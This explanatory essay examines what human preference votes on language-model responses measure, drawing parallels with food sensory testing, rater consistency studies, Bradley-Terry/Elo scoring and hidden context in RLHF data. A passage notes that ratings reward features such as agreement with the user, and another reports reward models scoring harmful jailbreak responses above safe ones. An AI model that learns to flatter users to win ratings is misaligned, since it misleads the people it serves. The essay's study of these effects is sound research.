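# What human preference comparisons of language models actually measure

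## What is being compared, and the three questions a rater can be asked

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Many prompts have no answer key, so developers show a person two or more responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. This task is called a preference comparison, and the person is called a rater. Companies and researchers use the choices to rank models and to train new ones.

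Food companies have long run tests in much the same format. In sensory science, the discipline that grew up around those tests, "can people tell these apart?", "how do they differ?" and "which do people like?" are separate questions, each with its own method and kind of assessor. Few researchers have applied these methods directly to language models, so the parallel is mostly an inference, and it does not hold in every respect.

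### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks how many days there are from February 20 to March 5, 2028. Response A reads, "14 days. 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days." Response B has a heading, numbered steps, a small table of the two months and a tip about spreadsheets, but its answer is 13 because one step counts 28 days in February. The rater presses one of four buttons below the responses: A, B, "tie" or "both are bad."

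Suppose the rater chooses B. The rater may have missed the error, noticed it but still found the worked steps more useful because fixing one line gives the right total, or skimmed both responses and liked the look of the longer one. In each case, the record shows only that B beat A. A vote for A would be just as hard to interpret, because the rater might have checked a calendar or might just dislike long answers.

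Some raters are members of the public. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Voters are unpaid, and LMArena attributes the quality of their votes to their interest in their own prompts.

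Developers also hire labelers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recruited workers through the online labor platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and early on roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. Other projects use experts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of preferences in creative writing, relied on 11 people experienced in evaluating such work.

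To rank models, an analyst starts from win rates. A model's win rate against another is the share of comparisons in which raters chose its response, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns many such results into one score per model. To train a model, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

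1. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion.
2. Where several people rated the same output, developers combine their judgments.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer and gives any response a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce responses the reward model scores highly.

Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons themselves.

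One vote can be used both to rank models and to train them. According to Arena's *How It Works*, votes shape the public leaderboards, and the company shares some of the feedback with model developers. It also sells evaluations to AI labs, according to Arena's *FAQ*. So a vote for B moves B's model slightly up a leaderboard and, if a developer trains on it, teaches the reward model to score responses like B a little higher, whatever the rater's reason for choosing B.

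### Three questions about a product

Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, traces the methods of sensory analysis to decisions about whether to sell a product. Managers wanted to know whether the product differed from an existing one, what characteristics people perceived in it, and whether consumers would like it. Nolden, Bomkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory evaluation of alternative proteins*, still organize their advice to food companies around these three questions. The panel sizes below are the ones Lawless gives as typical.

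| Test | Question | Assessors | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Can people tell the products apart? | Often screened employees, sometimes consumers | 40 to 80 |
| Descriptive analysis | In which attributes do they differ, and by how much? | A trained panel | 8 to 12 |
| Hedonic | Which do people like, or how much? | Regular users of this kind of product | 100 or more |

The triangle test is a common way to test discrimination. Each taster gets three coded samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. The experimenter knows which one it is, and a taster who guesses will be right a third of the time. Under Lawless's formula, a researcher with 50 tasters needs at least 23 correct picks to conclude, at the usual 5% threshold, that some people perceive a difference. The test doesn't show what the difference is or whether anyone would mind it.

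Descriptive analysis fills the first of those gaps. Panelists rate the intensity of each attribute, meaning a single quality that is judged separately, such as saltiness. Lawless reproduces a ballot for peanut butter with 19 scales, including ones for color, graininess, roasted aroma and the flavor left in the mouth, but none for liking.

A hedonic test measures only how much consumers like a product. They either rate their liking, often on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely," or try two products and choose the one they like better. The choice has no correct answer, so the analyst looks for a majority in either direction.

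In discrimination and descriptive tests, assessors make analytic judgments, reporting what they perceive in a product whether or not they like it. In hedonic tests, they report how much they like it. The method must match the objective, a principle Lawless calls the field's "central dogma," and the choice of assessor follows from the method. Panelists in descriptive analysis serve much like measuring instruments and need not buy the product. Consumers in a hedonic test must be users of the product but need no special acuity.

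In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela give two reasons not to ask a trained panel which product it likes. Training teaches assessors to set their own preferences aside and apply specific criteria, and a panel of about ten people cannot represent a market. The German Agricultural Society (DLG), in *Efficient planning, preparation, performance and evaluation of sensory tests (Part 1)*, rules out the practice under any circumstances because it considers trained testers no longer "normal" consumers.

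The opposite restriction, that ordinary consumers should not do analytic work, has weaker support. Lawless defends it by pointing out that consumers lack a common vocabulary, so a question about astringency makes little sense to someone who has never learned the term from examples. Ares and Varela reply that consumers' average ratings are often close to those of trained panels, even though individuals differ widely over what a word like "creaminess" means.

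### Which of the three "better" poses

Researchers can ask raters different questions about the same pair. *Sensory Evaluation Practices* (2004), a standard textbook, notes that a paired comparison can be either an acceptance test or a discrimination test. A researcher can give a taster two samples and ask which they like more or which is sweeter. Similarly, Anthropic collected one set of language-model comparisons by asking workers to choose the more *harmful* response, so those choices do not show which response the workers liked more.

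"Which response is better?" is a poor discrimination test because it doesn't reliably show whether raters can tell the responses apart. Anyone can see that A and B differ, but the difference is less obvious between two versions of the same model. If the votes split evenly, the voters may be unable to tell the versions apart, or half of them may strongly favor one version while the other half favor the other. A "tie" vote has the same ambiguity. A "both are bad" vote rates the responses against a standard of acceptability rather than against each other.

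That leaves liking and description, and a rater asked only which response is "better" could judge by either. A rater who chose B because they enjoyed it more has answered the question, and so has a rater who chose A after checking both responses for errors.

Arena's wording leans toward asking voters which response they like better. In *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, Arena tells voters to choose "which you prefer." On its other page for voters, it asks which answer "best fits your needs," which brings in usefulness but still leaves the voter to judge it. Arena deliberately gives voters no rubric. Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold so many people to one grading standard, so they asked only for a choice between two responses.

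Arena is the closest to a consumer test of all the arrangements in use. Voters write their own prompts and vote before learning which models they are judging, much as tasters receive food labeled with a three-digit code. But a food company screens people for how often they use the product and may set quotas for age or income, whereas Arena's voters are whoever chooses to take part.

Researchers who recruit their own participants word the question in various ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better," which is a hedonic question. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked which response is more helpful. Helpfulness is a very broad attribute, and without a definition or reference examples each rater has to decide what counts.

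Paid labelers usually get more direction. Anthropic's researchers asked workers for the "more helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful.

OpenAI went further with its 2022 InstructGPT models, giving labelers written definitions of "helpful," "truthful" and "harmless," with examples of each. For the final evaluations, it told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, though a much more helpful output could still win if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. When collecting the *training* comparisons, however, OpenAI had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. A labeler who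 finds B's steps useful could therefore more easily justify choosing B under the training instructions than under the evaluation instructions, which favor A because its number is right.

Each of these instructions combines hedonic and analytic judgment. OpenAI's labelers were told to check defined qualities, trade them off according to a rule, and then consider what they would like to receive if they were somebody else.

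Coyne sorts such arrangements by the role the rater plays. Under "extension," raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence," they supply information about some fact or about what their community thinks. Under "authority," a representative group has some right to decide how the system should behave. Coyne places OpenAI's project under extension, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected labelers partly for agreement with themselves. Coyne places Anthropic's project under evidence, but argues that raters who are simply asked which output they prefer may be exercising authority rather than supplying evidence.

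These roles only loosely match the panels used in sensory science. A labeler who extends the designers' judgment resembles a panelist whom the panel leader has calibrated against reference samples, and a representative sample of the public resembles a consumer panel. But a food company treats its consumers' votes as information and is free to launch the less popular product, whereas under Coyne's authority role the votes themselves give developers a reason to comply.

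Coyne complains that many instructions leave the labeler's role unclear. A labeler told to make sure that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless may wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Labelers will settle this differently, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why labelers disagree so often.

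### Whether the wording changes the answer

Raters' choices can change a lot depending on the question. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked the same 100 annotators which answer in each pair looked more human-written and which they would prefer to like or endorse. Each pair contained an AI-written answer and a real answer from an online platform. When the AI answers were generated in the most direct way, annotators judged them less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Treating the preference votes as a measure of human-likeness would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one may have primed the other, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by priming alone.

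*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) instead asked annotators three questions about each pair of texts: which responded better to the prompt, which better matched a given author's style, and which would be more useful to edit. Annotators agreed with one another more about content than about style. A single vote for the "better" text would have mixed a judgment people largely agree on with one they disagree on more.

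Splitting a judgment into parts has its own risks, however. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators either chose between two outputs or scored outputs against a rubric. The researchers had built the outputs to differ in quality, and the choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. Choosing was also faster, at a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. So overall choices can provide considerable information about quality even when nobody has defined it, though mostly when many choices are combined. In single comparisons, annotators picked the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time.

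Instructions also have limited influence on what raters do. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) guided annotators to focus on the substance of responses, then used a language model to classify their written reasons. Stylistic factors came up in 5.9% of the reasons, and echoing the user in 1.4%. The guidance may have worked, as the researchers inferred, but annotators who know they are supposed to ignore style will tend not to cite it even if it swayed them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that ratings reward features that raters were not asked to judge, including agreement with the user.

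### Where the parallel with food fails

If someone prefers the sweeter of two colas, no laboratory measurement can show that they are wrong about which one they like. But Response B gives the wrong number of days however much a rater enjoys reading it, and a traveler who books a hotel using that number will book one night too few.

One way around this is to keep factual questions out of preference tests. NVIDIA's documentation for its voting tool recommends human votes when there is no ground truth to score against, and another method when there is a ground truth and a metric that measures it. *Beyond Correctness* first screened its material for objective correctness, so that its experts would compare the quality of the writing. That brings the task nearer to tasting, but the experts worked from a calibrated rubric, and a sensory scientist would hesitate to call their judgments preferences.

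An open website cannot do this kind of screening, because users ask whatever they like and many requests mix fact with taste. Telling raters to value honesty also does not make them check facts. Anthropic's researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

The person judging is also often not the person who needed the answer. Food researchers take care to recruit people who eat the product. OpenAI's labelers compared responses to prompts that its customers had written, and could not see what the customers wanted the responses for. If the person counting days was planning a hotel stay, they needed the right total, but if it was a child learning to count across months, the steps may have mattered more. A labeler who has to guess the purpose is predicting someone else's satisfaction, which neither consumers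 nor trained panelists are asked to do in food tests. Arena's voters avoid this problem when they ask a question they need answered, but someone who is only trying out two models has no such need to judge the answers against.

Food tests also use more closely matched samples than this comparison does. Lawless wants test portions to have the same size and temperature and to vary only in the thing under study, and calls serving one product in a larger portion "very bad practice" unless portion size is the point. Responses A and B differ in length, layout, extra advice and correctness, so a single vote between them cannot show which difference decided it. To test whether the missing leap day mattered, a food laboratory would compare two versions of response B that differed only in the total.

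## How steady a vote is, and how votes become a score

Food researchers sometimes serve people two identical samples, which sensory scientists call a placebo pair. For example, they pour two cups of juice from one carton, label them with different codes and ask each taster which is better. Because the juice is the same, any preference people report comes from chance or from the way the test works.

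### Votes between identical samples

If people can't tell two cups apart but have to pick one, their votes should split about evenly. The researcher learns little from that, since an even split can also come from divided tastes. The researcher learns more by adding a "no preference" option, because people who can't tell the cups apart can then say so.

Many people name a favorite even when the samples are identical. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes a series of such tests on more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were identical potato chips and the ballot had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it. Moving the option on the response sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised their combined share to as much as 60%. Korean consumers used the option less than Americans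 did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, got a similar result with chips, orange juice and cookies, where a majority of people reported preferences between identical samples. Asking people to rate how much they liked each sample, instead of choosing between them, produced slightly fewer false preferences. The researchers treat these false preferences as a measure of the test's hidden demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to think an answer is expected of them.

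The placebo result can then serve as a baseline. Suppose that 35% of people choose each of two identical samples and 30% report no preference. In a test of two recipes with 200 people, a company should expect 70 votes for each recipe and 60 for no preference if nobody really prefers either recipe. A result of 90, 50 and 60 differs from the baseline by more than chance would usually produce (a chi-squared statistic of 11.4, against a 5% threshold of 5.99). A result of 70, 70 and 60 gives no evidence of a real preference, even though 140 people named a favorite. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues develop formal tests for this comparison in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. Researchers can also use the placebo pair to find and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option, but this greatly reduces the sample, according to *Paired preference tests*, a study of chips, milk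 and orange juice.

The order of tasting can affect which product people choose, especially when the products are hard to tell apart. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) describes a 1956 experiment with four pairs of whiskeys, ranging from identical to very different. Tasters favored whichever whiskey came first, and the tendency grew as the pair became more alike. But in a collection of 463 product tests that Hunt also reviews, the second product came out ahead more often than the first (36% of tests against 31%). To keep either product from benefiting from its position, researchers serve each one first to half of the tasters. The votes decided by order remain in the data, however, and pull the overall result toward 50%.

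Nobody can run exactly the same test with language models, because a rater would notice two identical texts. The nearest equivalent would be to compare two responses from one model to the same prompt at the same settings. One response might be better, but over many prompts neither side would be better on average. The share of ties on such pairs would show how readily raters declare a winner when the models are the same. The potato chip results suggest that this share depends partly on how many buttons a site offers for not naming a winner.

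### Asking the same person again

A placebo pair shows whether people report preferences they have no reason to hold, but researchers have to repeat a question to find out whether people stick to their preferences. *The relevance of initial hedonic judgements* (1999) did this with soft drinks and spirits, and its results cast doubt on the stability of people's preferences, even for such familiar products.

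*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same doubt to the data behind RLHF. Developers assume that a rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters' responses recovers the signal. Most of the debate has been about pooling, but the paper argues that the other two assumptions should be checked first. It draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or gave different answers when the wording changed. It sorts raters' responses into four types.

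| Type | What lies behind the response | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
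| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it, and represent real differences between people |

The researchers looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. Some people had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap was 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as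 either balanced or evasive.

These 44 cases do not show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. The paper's broader figures don't settle the question either. Among closely matching PRISM pairs, gaps of 15 points or more appeared in 136 of 683 (19.9%) in the main analysis, but in 54.9% of 43,933 in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores. The labels also depend on the researchers' own interpretation. They called a swing a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference that would explain it, so it is unsurprising that they put every swing on a greeting in that category.

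A second test used PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts that about 100 people had rated. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. On these, 70.8% of the paired scores were within 15 points and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, but in 7.9% of the paired scores the rater scored the other prompt clearly higher.

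Pooling scores across raters can average out the effects of rewording a prompt, but not always. Two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22.2% of raters moved by more than 30 points, because their shifts largely canceled out. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's average, and adding more raters would only have measured that shift more precisely. The raters may also have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

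In the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured consistency by comparing the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that rater's other scores, so "inconsistent" does not mean that raters contradicted themselves on a repeated question. They then split the raters at the median. The steadier half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In the appendix's simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the steadier half voted, and 11 did when only the other half voted.

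This measure can penalize careful judgment. A rater who finds one privacy question trivial and another alarming will have a wide spread of scores, while someone who gives every privacy question 95 will look consistent. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the link between steadiness and severity. Although the paper's discussion describes removing "only the most inconsistent annotators," the filter removes half of the annotators. The result shows that the choice of raters can change many verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

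They also answer several objections. One is that the raters were not paying attention. The authors reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with wording and content in ways carelessness would not explain. Another is that errors average out, or that a more elaborate statistical model could account for them. The authors accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on, but argue that a non-attitude contains no preference to recover and that errors leaning in one direction do not average out. The reactor prompts illustrate this last point better than the 18.6% figure does.

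The authors argue that checking is affordable, since a developer could repeat 5% of items for about 5% more money, or $250 on a $5,000 project. They think training may come to rely less on human preferences as developers find tasks with checkable answers, but they expect human judgment to stay central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. They concede that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is or how much it affects finished models.

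Most of this evidence comes from scores, and votes may be steadier. A rater who marks everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still choose the same winner. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better. A direct test would show raters some pairs twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first choice, and count how often they reverse it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 items in between.

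### How often raters agree with one another

Steady raters can still disagree with each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. Agreement was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, measured by a weighted kappa on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Raters favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody felt strongly. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

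Pooled ratings can produce a repeatable ranking even when agreement between individuals is low. In *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026), untrained tasters rated how closely plant-based foods resembled the animal products they imitate. Their agreement was close to zero (0.077 on a similar scale). The median taster ordered pairs of products the same way as the rest of the panel 65% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a panel of three and 72.5% for a panel of five. With at least 100 ratings per product, the full panel's ranking had a split-half reliability of 0.825, meaning that two halves of the panel produced largely the same order. A repeatable ranking can still be wrong, because if all the tasters mistook saltiness for meatiness, both halves would make the same mistake.

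Whether pooling helps therefore depends on why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into features of the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues read pairs on which raters had split. The most common cause was how much detail people wanted, a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32% respectively, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Errors led to disagreement because some raters missed them or cared less about them. Raters also split over whether a model should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. A single disagreement could have more than one cause.

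The question about February 20 to March 5 could produce several of these disagreements at once. One rater wants only the number, while another wants to see the working. A third misses the leap-day error in response B, and a fourth counts both the first and last days, gets 15, and rejects both responses. Averaging over more raters may correct for the one who missed the error, as long as most raters catch it, but it can't determine the right length for an answer if raters want different lengths.

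Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their categories make that plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not retest the raters to see whether their tastes held. The three authors who labeled the disagreements agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. Some apparent differences in taste could be momentary judgments like those Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Others could be differences in vocabulary, if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A repeat test would not detect those, because each rater could apply their own meaning consistently.

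### From votes to scores

Analysts usually pool votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score, s, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

`P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))`

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The gap between two models' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. A 60% win rate means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, which gives a gap of 0.405. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and multiplies the gap by about 174, so a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

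| Win rate | Score gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 35 |
| 58% | 0.323 | 56 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 382 |

Only the gaps between scores have meaning, since adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change any prediction. With many models, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the observed votes most likely.

The formula assumes that one score per model is enough for every voter and prompt. It also assumes that the gaps between scores add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. Early Arena data fits this assumption in at least one case with plenty of votes. Chiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their contests, and that the older model beat Claude 2.1 in 59%. From those rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4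 Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 75% of the time, and the observed rate was 76%.

Votes rarely fit the formula exactly, so Chiang and colleagues calculate margins of error that remain valid without an exact fit. Those margins describe how far the scores might move with a new sample of votes, but they don't show whether a single score describes the voters well.

A small Elo lead can look like mild agreement that one model is slightly better, even when raters strongly disagree. Suppose that 60% of raters favor A and choose it nine times in ten, while the other 40% favor B and choose it nine times in ten. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 56 Elo points. If each group's votes were scored separately, A would lead by 382 points in the first group and trail by 382 in the second.

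Random votes can produce the same 58%. If 40% of votes are coin flips, they contribute 20 percentage points to A's total. The remaining 38 points come from the other 60% of votes, so A wins 38/60 of those, or about 63%. The coin flips shrink A's lead from 95 Elo points to 56 but don't change the winner.

Two raters drawn at random will agree 51% of the time in all of these cases, so comparing different raters can't tell the cases apart. Asking the same rater twice can reveal the two camps. The figures below assume that each rater's two votes are independent, apart from that rater's overall leaning.

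| Who is voting | A's win rate | Two different raters agree | Same rater repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly toward A | 58% | 51% | 51% |
| Two camps, 60% for A and 40% for B | 58% | 51% | 82% |
| 40% choose at random, the rest lean toward A | 58% | 51% | 52% |

Collecting more votes doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. Going from 100 votes to 1,000 only narrows the margin of error on the 58% from about 10 percentage points to 3. Even the repeat test barely distinguishes a crowd with mild preferences from one in which many people vote at random. To tell those two apart, a researcher would need some pairs with an obvious winner, where only the random voters would often choose the loser.

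### One score for raters who want different things

With more than two options, pooling raters who differ can even change how the options rank. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study votes affected by something missing from the data, which they call hidden context. It may be who the rater is, what the rater was asked to judge, or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to such votes ranks the options by their Borda count if there is unlimited data and every pair is compared equally often. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. The name comes from an old voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

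The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. So if every option faces the same opponents equally often, the option with more total wins must have the higher score, whichever opponents it beat.

If 60% of raters rank three models X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X wins 60% of votes against Y and 60% against Z, for an average of 60%. Y wins only 40% against X but 100% against Z, for an average of 70%, so Y gets the top score, although most raters prefer X to each of the other two. If Z were removed, X would move into first place even if no rater changed their mind. Chiang and colleagues weight Arena's votes so that every pair of models counts equally, which is the condition the theorem requires. A model's place on such a leaderboard can therefore depend on which other models are listed.

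Votes also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users vote on whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of benefit by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 units but loses the vote 80% to 20%, so RLHF would teach the chatbot to leave it out. No method of analyzing the votes could fix this in general, because the votes would be the same if the poorer students gained only half a unit. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme views decide.

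None of this matters if each rater's departures from the average opinion are random and follow the same pattern for every option, because the fitted scores then put the options in the same order as their average benefit. Developers rely on this condition when they treat disagreement as noise. It does not hold when one group of raters consistently likes long answers and another consistently dislikes them.

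Siththaranjan and colleagues also found hidden context in real data. When a reward model is trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, the data does not include which question the rater was answering. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

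Reward models can also predict a clear winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority-vote scores from HelpSteer2 and measured the gap it predicted between two responses. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner. It was still 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and some the other, much larger than the 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. A language model trained with this reward model would get nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone preferred.

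Both groups of researchers propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues then judged responses by the low end of the range, which favors responses that few raters would object to. One version of this method reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful response scored higher to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range can come from firm disagreement or from careless voting, and a developer would still have to ask some of the raters again to find out which.

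## Which differences between responses predict the choice

To find out what a rater likes about a response, a researcher needs a description of each response as well as the votes. Asking the rater the same question twice can confirm which response the rater favors, but not why. Food researchers combine descriptions of foods with ratings of how much people like them in a method called preference mapping.

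### Linking a description to liking

In preference mapping, a trained panel rates the attributes of a set of products, and consumers say how much they like the same products. The most relevant version here, external preference mapping, then has three steps:

1. The analyst averages the panel's ratings into a table with a row for each product and a column for each attribute.
2. Some attributes rise and fall together, as roasted aroma and bitterness might in coffee, so the analyst condenses the columns into a few summary dimensions, often two.
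3. For each consumer, the analyst fits an equation that predicts liking from a product's position on those dimensions.

*Sensory characteristics and consumer segmentation of fried sweetpotato for expanded markets* explains why the last step treats consumers separately. Traditional methods predict average liking from the average description, which assumes that consumers behave alike. If half of them love bitter coffee and half hate it, the analyst could wrongly conclude that bitterness doesn't matter. Each consumer's equation can also include squared terms, which allow for someone who likes moderate sweetness better than either extreme.

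*Impact of beverage temperature on consumer preferences for black coffee* describes a large study in which researchers brewed coffee at three strengths, three levels of extraction and three brewing temperatures. An expert panel described the coffees, and consumers rated how much they liked them. Strength had the largest effect on both the descriptions and the ratings, while brewing temperature had a weak effect at most.

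*AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* divides coffee drinkers into groups of 57 and 61. One group preferred coffees with dark chocolate, roasted and caramel notes, and the other preferred tea-like, floral and fruity ones. An earlier analysis had found two similar groups, but membership overlapped by only about 25% for the "roasted" groups and 34% for the "fruity" ones. So the broad split in taste looks more reliable than any one person's assignment to a group.

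A panel's description may also fail to explain what people like. In *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces*, one group of consumers preferred browner, coarser sauces and disliked lumpy or salty ones. In two other groups, none of the panel's attributes significantly predicted preference. Those consumers may have cared about something the panel didn't rate.

### The same idea for text

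For a choice between two responses, the corresponding equation is:

`P(choose A) = σ(b + w·d)`

Here d lists how much more of each attribute A has than B, with a minus sign where A has less. The list w gives each attribute's weight, which is how far a one-unit difference in that attribute shifts the choice. The product w·d multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. The number b measures any leaning toward A when the listed attributes don't differ, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the total into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve, but applies it to the difference between two models' overall scores instead of the differences between two responses' attributes.

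Suppose A is one unit more correct than B and one unit less concise, so d = (1, −1), and b is zero. Two raters see exactly these differences but weight them differently.

| Rater | Weight on correctness | Weight on conciseness | Total | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

The raters agree on how the responses differ but tend to prefer different ones. An equation fitted to both raters' votes on varied pairs would weight correctness and conciseness about equally, which would not describe either rater.

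The equation counts each extra unit of an attribute as much as the last, so it can't represent a rater who likes medium-length answers best. It also uses the same weights for every prompt, although a rater might want accuracy above all in an answer about drug doses and care more about wit in a limerick. Even if the equation predicts choices well, people may not make them by adding up weighted differences.

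To use the equation, a researcher needs values of d for thousands of pairs. A trained panel could supply them but would be slow, so researchers have used software instead.

### Letting software find the attributes

Most studies of preference data test attributes the researchers chose in advance, which limits what they can find. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the attributes from the responses themselves, in three steps.

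1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of active features. Each dataset got 32 features, about four of them active for a typical pair. A feature might correspond to the use of emojis, with its sign showing which response had more of them.
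2. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in words. Another model applied that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers dropped any feature whose values didn't significantly match its description, which left about 20 of the 32 on average.
3. They used a version of the equation above to test whether each feature predicted the votes, holding the difference in length constant.

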